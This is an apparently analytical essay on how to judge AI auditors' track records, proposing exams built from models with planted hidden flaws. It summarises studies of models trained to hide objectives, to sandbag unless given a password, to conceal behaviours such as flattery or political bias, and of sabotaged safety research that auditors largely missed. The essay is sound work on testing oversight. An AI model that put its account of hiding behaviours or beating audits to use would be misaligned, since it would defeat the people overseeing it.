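The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good auditors would appear to differ only one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the comparison would detect a real difference of this size four times in five.

For detection rates of 60% and 80%, the average is 70%. The first term in the brackets is 1.270 and the second is 0.531. The square of their sum, divided by 0.04, is 81.1, so each auditor must have examined about 82 flawed models. If one model in ten is flawed, that takes about 820 audits per auditor. Brundage and colleagues gave $300,000 as the low end for a basic frontier audit. At that price, each auditor's record would cost about $246 million.

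Bigger differences take fewer audits to detect. The formula gives about 10 flawed models each for Firm A and Firm B, or 100 audits, though it is only approximate for numbers this small. Few firms could offer even that many audits of comparable models.

With a realistic record, a worse auditor can easily match or beat a better one by luck. Suppose two auditors have each done 20 audits, and each encountered two flawed models. An auditor with a 60% detection rate has about a 54% chance of finding at least as many flaws as one with an 80% rate. Even if an auditor is known to have caught eight flaws out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the auditor's true detection rate runs from 44% to 97%.

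These calculations also assume that both auditors face equally difficult flaws. An auditor with careless clients may build an excellent record by finding easy flaws. Planting flaws in models would remove both the long wait and the uneven difficulty.

### Outcomes seldom arrive

Many missed flaws will never come to light, although the arithmetic so far has assumed that they all do. A hidden trigger may never occur in ordinary use, the developer may retire the model before the flaw shows, or the damage may look like an ordinary bug.

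Missed flaws that stay hidden flatter bad auditors most. If a share *s* of the missed flaws eventually surfaces, an outsider who counts only known flaws will see this detection rate:

**apparent detection rate = d ÷ (d + s(1 − d))**

If one in ten missed flaws surfaces, Firm A, which catches 80% of flaws, appears to catch 98%, and Firm B, which catches 20%, appears to catch 71%. If no missed flaws surface, both firms appear to catch every flaw.

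Financial auditors have had far longer to work on this problem, but researchers still disagree about how many errors they miss. Doxey and colleagues report that between 2004 and 2021 the American audit regulator found 4,412 audits deficient, but that these inspections uncovered only 233 restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts. They infer that serious errors are uncommon even in deficient audits. However, the inspectors, who check whether auditors followed the standards, may also miss errors in the accounts.

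Other researchers have tried to estimate how much misreporting goes undetected. Doxey and colleagues cite a study suggesting that 41% of American companies were materially misstating their accounts before the reforms that followed Enron. In another study, no executives admitted to fraud when researchers asked directly, but the researchers estimated a rate of 12.4% over five years using an indirect method of questioning. Doxey and colleagues doubt that undetected misreporting is widespread, and they are right that such estimates rest on strong assumptions. But their own argument depends on restatements and decades of inspections, which AI auditors don't have.

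An auditor's successful findings are also hard for outsiders to see. When government institutes reported safety problems before a release, the developers fixed them, so the public never used the flawed model. If an evaluator warns that criminals could misuse a model and the developer then strengthens the safeguards, no misuse may follow, and an outsider could mistake the warning for a false alarm.

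Much of the rest is confidential. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. For METR's October 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe most of what was missing, but readers can't check whether the evidence justified those conclusions.

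### When experience produces skill

People can do a job for decades without getting better at it, so experience doesn't by itself show that a firm without a measurable record is competent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when experts' intuitions deserve trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying how well experts such as fire commanders make decisions, and Kahneman had spent much of his showing how often intuition fails, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

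Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues to what is going on, and the person must have had enough practice with good feedback to learn them. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, because infants do show early signs and the nurses soon learned which ones had been ill. Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition, and in one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, highly educated specialists made no better forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

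In some environments, experience gives people false confidence in their judgment. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease to them. An AI auditor who passes nearly every model and hears of no trouble could become just as confident with no better reason.

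AI evaluators get fast, clear feedback on some parts of the job. An engineer who suspects that a test harness is cutting off a model's answers can change a setting, rerun the test and see the result within hours. After a few hundred such problems, that engineer's hunches about them are probably worth trusting. Someone who judges whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested may wait years to find out whether they were right, and by then the models will have changed.

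Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness in skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in most professions. They give the example of financial auditors, who may be expert with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A buyer should therefore ask, for each task, whether the evaluator has had the chance to learn it.

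An auditor's confidence is a poor substitute for that information. Kahneman and Klein found that people often feel sure because their evidence fits together neatly, even when that evidence is flimsy. They were writing about intuition, though, and much of an auditor's work is slow and deliberate. An auditor with little feedback can still calculate an error margin correctly or follow a sound procedure.

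### Findings that other people have checked

Some parts of an evaluator's record are open to outside checking. The best-documented case is METR's time horizon, an estimate of how long a task an AI model can complete. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert five hours. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

**chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))**

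Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

METR's fitting software mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat and the estimated horizons of the strongest models too high. METR fixed this on 3 March 2026, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. It then published an explanation and a search for other weak points (METR, 2026). Leaving out tasks whose text was publicly available cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. Another test altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance. Its estimated horizon still fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper.

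This correction is good evidence of METR's honesty and statistical skill. Counting a firm's corrections would be misleading, however, since a firm that has never corrected anything may be careful or may never have checked its work. It is more useful to ask whether a firm measured the damage from a mistake and then looked for related errors.

Outsiders have since reworked METR's numbers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models using a more flexible curve, which predicted results better. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI models than tasks that take humans 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty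 in the human times. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28–47%, whereas most of METR's own alternative methods had lowered the figures for recent models.

METR's trend has therefore held up better than its figure for any one model. Both outsiders used METR's data, so they tested its analysis but not whether its tasks resemble real work. They could do this only because METR had published so much. A firm that kept its data secret would have avoided the embarrassment.

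A government body's testing record can look sound even when it omits an important measurement. NIST had regularly tested face recognition software for years. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that NIST did not measure differences between demographic groups until outside researchers had shown that they mattered. It had therefore missed that such software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. A buyer could have confirmed every figure in NIST's earlier reports without noticing this gap.

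Disclosed vulnerabilities are the most convincing single items in an auditor's record. If an auditor publishes a way around a model's safeguards, anyone with the same access can check that it works. But a list of successes doesn't show how much the auditor missed. A firm that lists 12 vulnerabilities may have found 12 of the 15 that existed, or 12 of 60. The buyer should at least ask how many models the firm examined, how long it spent, and whether the developers reproduced the findings.

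### Scoring an evaluator's forecasts

Evaluators can also build a record by publishing probabilities for events that will soon have a clear outcome. For example, before a model's release they could state the chance that someone will publish a working way around its safeguards within 90 days. The Brier score measures how good such forecasts are. It is the average squared gap between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

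**Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²**

Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two firms, C and D, make forecasts for five models:

| Model | Did it happen? | Firm C's forecast | Firm D's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | No | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | No | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.118** | **0.200** |

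Both firms favored the correct outcome for four models and the wrong one for the fifth. Firm C's squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.118. Firm D's are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.200, a worse score because Firm D was certain when it was wrong.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If an evaluator believes the chance is *q* but announces *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *f* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and Fithian used a set of them to compare methods of estimating time horizons.

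When flaws are rare, an auditor that does no work can again score well. If one model in 20 is flawed, a firm that always forecasts 5% will score 0.0475, which looks far better than Firm C's 0.118. Buyers should compare only scores on the same questions, and check that the firm did better than someone who quoted the usual rate. They should also insist on date-stamped forecasts and on questions the firm didn't choose. Developers may act on a forecast and change the outcome, which is a reason to keep some forecasts sealed until the date they cover has passed.

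To score a forecast, someone also has to measure the outcome well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Less than two months later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. Cotra, who had since joined METR, gave a range that anyone could check and conceded early that it looked wrong, which few experts do. But METR's 95% confidence interval for that one model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range she had given for the whole year, and such an imprecise measurement would make even a good forecaster hard to score.

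Scored forecasts can also help evaluators improve. An evaluator who makes 50 forecasts a year gets feedback 50 times, which is much closer to the conditions under which Kahneman and Klein expect skill to develop.

### Developers decide who can build a record

Evaluators can't build much of a record on frontier models unless a developer gives them access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and desks. METR had worked on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with others.

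Anthropic reasonably wants its evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to understand how evaluations of them go wrong, but the best place to acquire that expertise is inside a frontier developer. Organisations that are given access gain experience, publications and a famous client, which help them get access again. Suppose one firm audits ten models a year and an equally skilled firm audits one. If one model in ten is flawed, the first firm will encounter a flawed model about once a year and the second about once a decade. The difference between their lists of findings will mostly reflect how many models each firm had the chance to audit.

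Developers can also shape what an auditor's record contains. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue controlled the scope and released the results through its own public relations channels. The auditors reviewed the documents for only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Nobody could fairly judge ORCAA's technical ability from that audit.

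Developers can usually take back what they grant an auditor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at will. Gyges is concerned with independence, but the threat of revocation could also distort auditors' track records. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. If the boldest evaluators lose access first, their records will end early while more accommodating evaluators keep adding to theirs.

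Governments also divide opportunities unevenly. Adan and colleagues studied three joint tests by an international network of ten public AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. For a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and labelled test data in Kiswahili. Its staff are credited as co-authors of the report, but there is no documented case of Kenya running a model. This work is good evidence that the Kenyan team can design tasks, but it does not show whether the team could run a whole evaluation, because there is no record of the team getting the chance.

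## Testing auditors on models with planted flaws

Someone who plants a flaw in a model knows what an auditor should find, so they can check the auditor's report against it. In what researchers call an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

An auditing game provides the ground truth that ordinary audits lack, and the organiser can include enough flawed models to compare auditors fairly.

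Organisers can be sure that a planted flaw exists, but they can't be sure that a model they left alone has no flaws. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) warn in *AuditBench* that their models kept some odd behaviours from before the flaws were planted, so an auditor may report a real problem that nobody put there.

### Games with human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) described the auditing game that later ones build on. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the system that grades its answers during training, whether or not the answers were good, and then trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams searched for the aim without knowing what it was, and three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues report.

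Three of the four teams won, which is encouraging, but the game had only one flawed model and no clean ones, so it couldn't show whether a team would raise false alarms. The one loss doesn't prove that the team lacked skill, because its level of access may have been the cause.

A game at the UK AI Security Institute shows more clearly how much access matters, because the same people played it twice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests, which is known as sandbagging. The organisers prepared five models, three of which did not sandbag. The other two did worse on some tests than they could have, which the organisers proved by using a password that restored full performance.

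In the first phase, a team of three or four people had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three clean models, and the only model they were confident in recommending for release was Cedar, a sandbagger.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours with the same five models and could now train them on a few correctly worked examples. Nobody had told the team how it did in the first phase. Training on a single example raised Cedar's scores sharply, and the team increased its estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one of the clean models, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger and finished with two right out of five.

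The extra hours may have helped a little, but the team caught Cedar with a method that the first phase had ruled out. An organiser who ran only that phase might have concluded that the team couldn't catch a model like Cedar. Lack of time also mattered, because the team never tried the new method on the test where the second sandbagger was underperforming. Later analysis suggests that it would have worked.

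The team's stated probabilities had Brier scores of 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, both worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. But five models are far too few for a reliable score, and the organisers had designed them to defeat this team. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

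### An AI investigator on 56 models

Human games are slow, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a set of 56 models for an AI investigator to audit. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in four models, using different training methods, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

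The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned a target model until it had written about 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another AI model judged whether any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target model and each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. A human team could not realistically run that many, and a person would remember a model's hidden behaviour after learning it in the first audit.

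| What the investigator could use | Share of audits in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus writing text for the model to continue | about 35% |
| The same, with a second AI writing many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus records of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

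The second and third rows involve the same basic technique. It helped only when the software automated most of it, because the investigator seldom used it well on its own. In two thirds of the audits where the investigator could have given the model text to continue, it never did.

Some tools made the investigator worse even though they turned up good evidence. Investigators who read records of earlier conversations questioned the model about a third as often as those who had only chat, and based many of their questions on ideas from the records. They were better at spotting models that give in to users who are wrong, finding this in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for investigators with only chat. But they found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits, while investigators with only chat found it in 60.

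Investigators also misread evidence they had. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The records described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool reveals and what its user concludes the "tool-to-agent gap".

A buyer should expect the same gap in human auditors. A firm may own the best tools for examining a model's internals and still have staff who rarely use them, or who follow every false lead the tools produce. Testing the tools alone would not reveal this, so an exam has to cover the whole audit, with the people and tools the firm would use for a client.

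The 58% figure is also specific to these models. The investigator's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Two equally skilled firms could therefore get very different scores if they audited different sets of models.

The scoring was also generous. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the investigator could never raise a false alarm about a clean one, and it needed only one good guess in ten. A client given ten guesses, nine of them wrong, would have to do a lot of checking to find the right one.

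### People and AI models auditing the same cases

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a game with many more human auditors, who examined records of research projects instead of models. One researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then repeated nine of them while deliberately steering the result to a wrong conclusion. The researcher sabotaged three of the nine in two different ways, so there were ten honest records and twelve sabotaged ones.

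Twenty-five people performed 104 audits. For each audit they had 90 minutes of working time, the complete record, AI assistants, and as much computing power as they wanted for checking the results. They knew that about half the records were sabotaged.

The auditors put the probability of sabotage above 50% in 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records (a 55% detection rate) and in 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones (a 35% false alarm rate). Shenoy and colleagues also compared every audit of a sabotaged record with every audit of an honest one. The auditors were more suspicious of the sabotaged record 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, which was within the margin of error. The auditors identified a specific act of sabotage in only 17% of their chances to do so.

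A false alarm rate of 35% would be far too high for ordinary work. If one record in 100 were sabotaged and the auditors performed as they did in the game, only 1.6% of their warnings would be correct.

Fifteen of the auditors described their background in machine learning and AI safety, and Shenoy and colleagues found no clear link between background and success. Auditors also didn't visibly improve with practice, although they learned the right answer after every audit. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter, because some background categories contained only one or two people and most auditors did few audits. The researchers think auditors with more research experience might do much better.

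Nine AI models audited the same records but could not run experiments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 identified 32% of the acts of sabotage and directed its suspicion correctly in 73% of comparisons. It probably outperformed the average human at identifying sabotage, though with so few records the difference could be due to chance.

Nearly all the human auditors started with two audits written by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On average, they identified no more of the sabotage than the model had in a single audit. In one case, the model had correctly identified an act of sabotage, but nobody who audited that record reported it, even in part.

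AI auditors need testing as much as human auditors do, and they are easier to test because a fresh copy of a model has no memory of earlier attempts. But their results go out of date faster. Across the nine models, general ability correlated closely with success at identifying sabotage, so a firm that changes the model behind its AI investigator should retake its exam.

### How fingerprint examiners were tested

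Examiners matched fingerprints for the courts for about a century before anyone measured their accuracy on a large scale. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 American examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger because they had collected the prints themselves or chosen them from known people. The National Institute of Justice calls this a black box study because it measures whether conclusions are right without considering how the examiners reached them. That makes it a good model for AI auditing, whose methods are unsettled.

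The examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out 7.5% of true matches. Eighty-five percent of the examiners made at least one mistake of the second kind. Yet 65% of participants had said they weren't aware of having made one since their training, so their ordinary work had evidently given them poor feedback.

Ulery and colleagues found that skill had several largely independent dimensions. One examiner hardly ever reached a conclusion, and so never ruled out a true match but confirmed only 16% of them. An AI auditor could similarly protect its record by calling every difficult model "inconclusive". Years of experience were not significantly linked to accuracy. Certified examiners reached conclusions more often than uncertified ones, but the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

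A test of 100 pairs measures the accuracy of the profession better than that of any one examiner. Each examiner saw about 33 pairs from different fingers, and someone who made no false match among 33 could still have a true error rate as high as 9%. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 156 examiners, found that one person had made most of the false matches, so the average was a poor guide to that examiner's accuracy.

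Forensic laboratories also use proficiency tests, in which an organiser regularly sends out samples with known answers. These tests can be too easy to be informative. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that error rates on one large American company's firearms tests are generally 1% or less. The company's customers are laboratories that need to pass, and the paper reports that its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make tests easier.

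In 2023, the same company sent out a much harder test. Examiners had to say whether certain bullets came from a particular gun, and none of the bullets did. For the three difficult bullets, examiners gave 161 wrong answers, 272 right ones and 407 "inconclusive" ones. The error rate is 19% if inconclusive answers count as acceptable, 37% if the marker leaves them out, and 68% if they count as failures. Scurich and Albright argue that organisers must score every answer and justify their scoring rule.

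ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), usually known as ISO/IEC 17043, is a standard for test organisers that covers their impartiality, the statistical design of their tests, how they establish the right answers, whether all participants get equivalent samples, and how participants can appeal. Accredited organisers had until 31 May 2026 to move to this edition, according to *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023), a notice from ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies. ISO/IEC wrote the standard for every kind of body that tests, inspects or certifies, so an organiser of exams for AI auditors could adopt it, but would still have to produce the samples, which is the hard part.

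### An exam for Firm A and Firm B

The developer in the earlier example wants to know whether Firm A or Firm B is more likely to find a hidden flaw in a model that writes code. It could ask an independent organiser to test both firms before hiring either.

The organiser first prepares 30 coding models, of which ten insert security holes under various rare conditions and 20 are clean. Ten flawed models are enough to detect a gap as large as the one supposed between these firms, as the earlier sample-size calculation showed. If Firm A really finds 80% of such flaws and Firm B 20%, the chance that Firm B finds at least as many of the ten as Firm A is under 0.3%.

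The clean models are used to measure false alarms, and the test needs many of them. A firm that raised no false alarms on ten clean models could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 26%. If it raised none on 20, the upper limit would fall to 14%. The clean models should also have gone through some harmless extra training, because otherwise a firm could identify the flawed models just from signs of tampering.

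The organiser doesn't tell the firms how many models are flawed. A firm that knew exactly ten were flawed could stop looking after finding ten, or flag the most suspicious of the remaining models to reach ten. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) notes that the follow-up fingerprint study didn't tell participants what share of the pairs were true matches, and didn't let them skip or reorder the pairs.

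Both firms should get the same access that the developer would give them in the real audit. If that includes training the model, they must be able to train it in the exam too, or the exam could repeat what happened with Cedar. They should also get equal computing budgets, and accounts that don't reveal who they are, since Zhong and colleagues found that some models respond differently to different people.

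The cost depends largely on the time limit. The team in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 each, and still ran out of time. At that rate, 30 models would take 1,440 person-hours, or nine weeks for a team of four. If an hour costs $150, each firm's exam would cost $216,000 in labour alone. That is a lot to spend on vetting an auditor, but it is less than Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for a single frontier audit, and several clients could share the result.

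For each model, a firm submits the probability that the model has a serious flaw and one description of that flaw. The organiser accepts a description only if a developer could use it to fix the problem, much as Shenoy and colleagues did in their game. If a firm reports a problem in a supposedly clean model, independent engineers check it before the organiser counts it as a false alarm, because the firm may have found a real flaw.

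The organiser announces the scoring rule in advance. The rule should use the Brier score for the probabilities, because it gives firms no reason to exaggerate their confidence. In the sandbagging game, by contrast, the team could win outright only by giving each sandbagger a probability of at least 90%. A team that believed 80% therefore had a reason to say 90%, and Taylor and colleagues think their team probably did exaggerate. For counting detections and false alarms, the rule should treat any probability above 50% as a warning. A firm that wants to answer "inconclusive" has to give a probability instead.

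Suppose the exam produces the results below. The third auditor, who flags every model, is included for comparison. The last two rows show how informative each auditor's report on the developer's own model would be if the chance of a flaw was 10% before the audit and the exam measured each auditor's rates exactly.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Auditor who flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
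| Clean models flagged, out of 20 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Chance of a flaw after a warning | 47% | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean report | 2% | 8% | no clean reports |

Firm B's warnings look more trustworthy because it never raised a false alarm, though a test on 20 clean models can't show that it never would. The developer should still choose Firm A, because a developer can investigate a false warning and dismiss it but wouldn't know to investigate a flaw that nobody reported.

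### Objections to the exam

A test of auditors loses its value once candidates know which flaws might be planted. The 14 behaviours in AuditBench are public. A candidate who named ten of them at random, without looking at the model, would include the planted one 71% of the time and beat the AI investigator's best result. AI candidates have the same advantage if their training data included a description of the test.

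The organiser therefore has to keep the flaws secret and plant new ones for each round, which makes it harder to compare a firm examined in March with one examined in September. To help with this, the organiser can have the same AI investigator audit every new set of models. If it finds half the flaws in one set and a quarter in another, the second set is probably harder. This is only a rough guide, because people and AI models don't find the same things difficult. In the research game, people and AI each found some sabotage that the other missed completely.

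The objection that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones is harder to answer. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planting a behaviour with a little extra training may leave traces that make it easier to find than a flaw that emerged gradually. Taylor and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite for their own models, because a flaw that a model was deliberately trained to hide may be harder to find than one that arose by accident. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger, so a firm that finds 80% of planted flaws should not advertise an 80% detection rate for natural ones.

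The ranking of two firms is likely to be more reliable than their scores, but it isn't certain either. In AuditBench, tools for examining a model's internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but lowered it slightly on the two groups trained hardest not to confess. A firm that relied on such tools could beat a rival on an exam built from the first group but not on one built from the others. The organiser should therefore plant flaws in several ways. Developers could also contribute older models in which they later found a natural flaw, provided they kept the discovery private.

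Realistic tests are easier to build for fingerprint examiners than for AI auditors, because AI auditing has no comparable stock of solved cases. Ulery and colleagues could draw difficult pairs of prints from searches of a police database covering more than 58 million people, and most of the examiners who answered a survey agreed that the prints resembled their normal work.

Candidates may also train for the exam. This is harmless if the exam covers enough kinds of flaw, because the training is then also practice for the job. But if the organiser keeps planting the same kind, firms may learn to find that kind and little else. A firm could also send its best people to the exam and its newest recruits to the client. The organiser can counter this by issuing results to a named team, and the client can insist on hiring that team.

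People may try harder when they know they are being tested. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 American study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones. Their laboratory in Houston now adds invented cases to its normal workload, with fictitious suspects and police paperwork. Between 2015 and 2018 its quality staff submitted 973 of these cases, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

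An AI developer could do something similar by hiring a firm for an apparently ordinary audit of a model with a planted flaw. The test would be harder to disguise than in Houston, where thousands of cases arrive in standard packaging. An audit firm may have only a few clients and would expect to interview staff and read internal documents. The test would work best for narrow jobs, such as checking a model's safeguards, where the auditor needs little more than access to the model. Firms could agree in their contracts that an occasional job will be a test, without knowing which one.

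## Comparing evaluators when the right answer is unknown

A client who can't arrange an exam with planted flaws can still give one real model to several evaluators and compare their findings. If the evaluators measured the same thing and got clearly different answers, at least one is wrong. If they agree, they may still all have made the same mistake.

### What happened when governments tested the same models

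The International Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The network published each institute's scores on two of the tests, one of school maths and one of reading comprehension (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

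| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, first results | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Maths, after joint debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

On the maths test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to the limit on how much the model could write and to how the software picked the final answer out of the text. Singapore's corrected score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

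The gap in reading comprehension was wider, at 9.4 points between the UK and the US, but it came from a deliberate choice about prompting. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team told it to reason first and spent extra time tuning the prompt. The British score is a fair estimate of how the model does with plain instructions, and the American score is a better guide to what it can do. A client who saw only the scores couldn't have told which gap came from a fault.

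Joint debugging finds faults, but it also makes the results less independent. Teams tend to stop looking for bugs once their numbers match. The final agreement between Singapore and the US is therefore weaker evidence than if both had reached 96% separately.

The second exercise tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Nine members took part: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore ran the models in every language, while the other members mostly helped translate the prompts and judge the answers. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin.

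The annotators sometimes disagreed about what the right answer was. When one model explained how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, but the English annotator thought a similar answer was not. Canadian staff pointed out that a prompt meant to test for copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. An annotator applying Canadian law and one applying the law of a country with longer copyright could label the same answer differently and both be correct.

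The third exercise tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the same nine members took part, and that one group of tests covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information while another covered cybersecurity. The European Commission (2025) announced in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* that its AI Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests. The other two were the UK and Australia. All three started from a common setup, then each varied different settings to see what changed.

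The network set out to improve its methods, not to rank its members. After the pilot, the members mostly divided the work instead of duplicating it, so the later exercises provide little evidence about which institute is the most skilled. A comparison meant to judge evaluators would require each one to do the whole job alone and submit its results and logs before seeing anyone else's, and debugging could follow.

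### Competent analysts can reach different results

Even a comparison like that would need careful interpretation. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same data on football players and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The teams showed each other their methods and could revise them before submitting final results.

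Twenty teams found a statistically significant link between players' skin tone and red cards, and nine did not. The teams estimated the odds ratio, which is 1 if skin tone makes no difference and 2 if dark-skinned players have twice the odds of a red card. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Much of the variation came from reasonable decisions, such as whether to adjust for a player's position or the league. The 29 teams used 21 combinations of such adjustments. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their colleagues' ratings of the analyses explained much of the variation in results.

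Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) later reanalysed the project and argued that much of the spread in results arose because the question was vague enough for teams to interpret it differently. If so, a client who asks two firms whether a model is "dangerous" should expect different answers, partly because the client's question is vague.

When two firms' scores differ, a client can often find out whether the cause is their choice of settings or a mistake by asking each firm to rerun its test with the other's settings. If the scores then match, the gap came from the settings, and each firm has to defend its own as the right ones for the client's question. If the scores still differ by more than chance would explain, one of the firms probably has a bug. Firms could also report how much their result changes under other reasonable settings, so that a client could see the spread from one firm's work alone.

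### Estimating error rates from agreement

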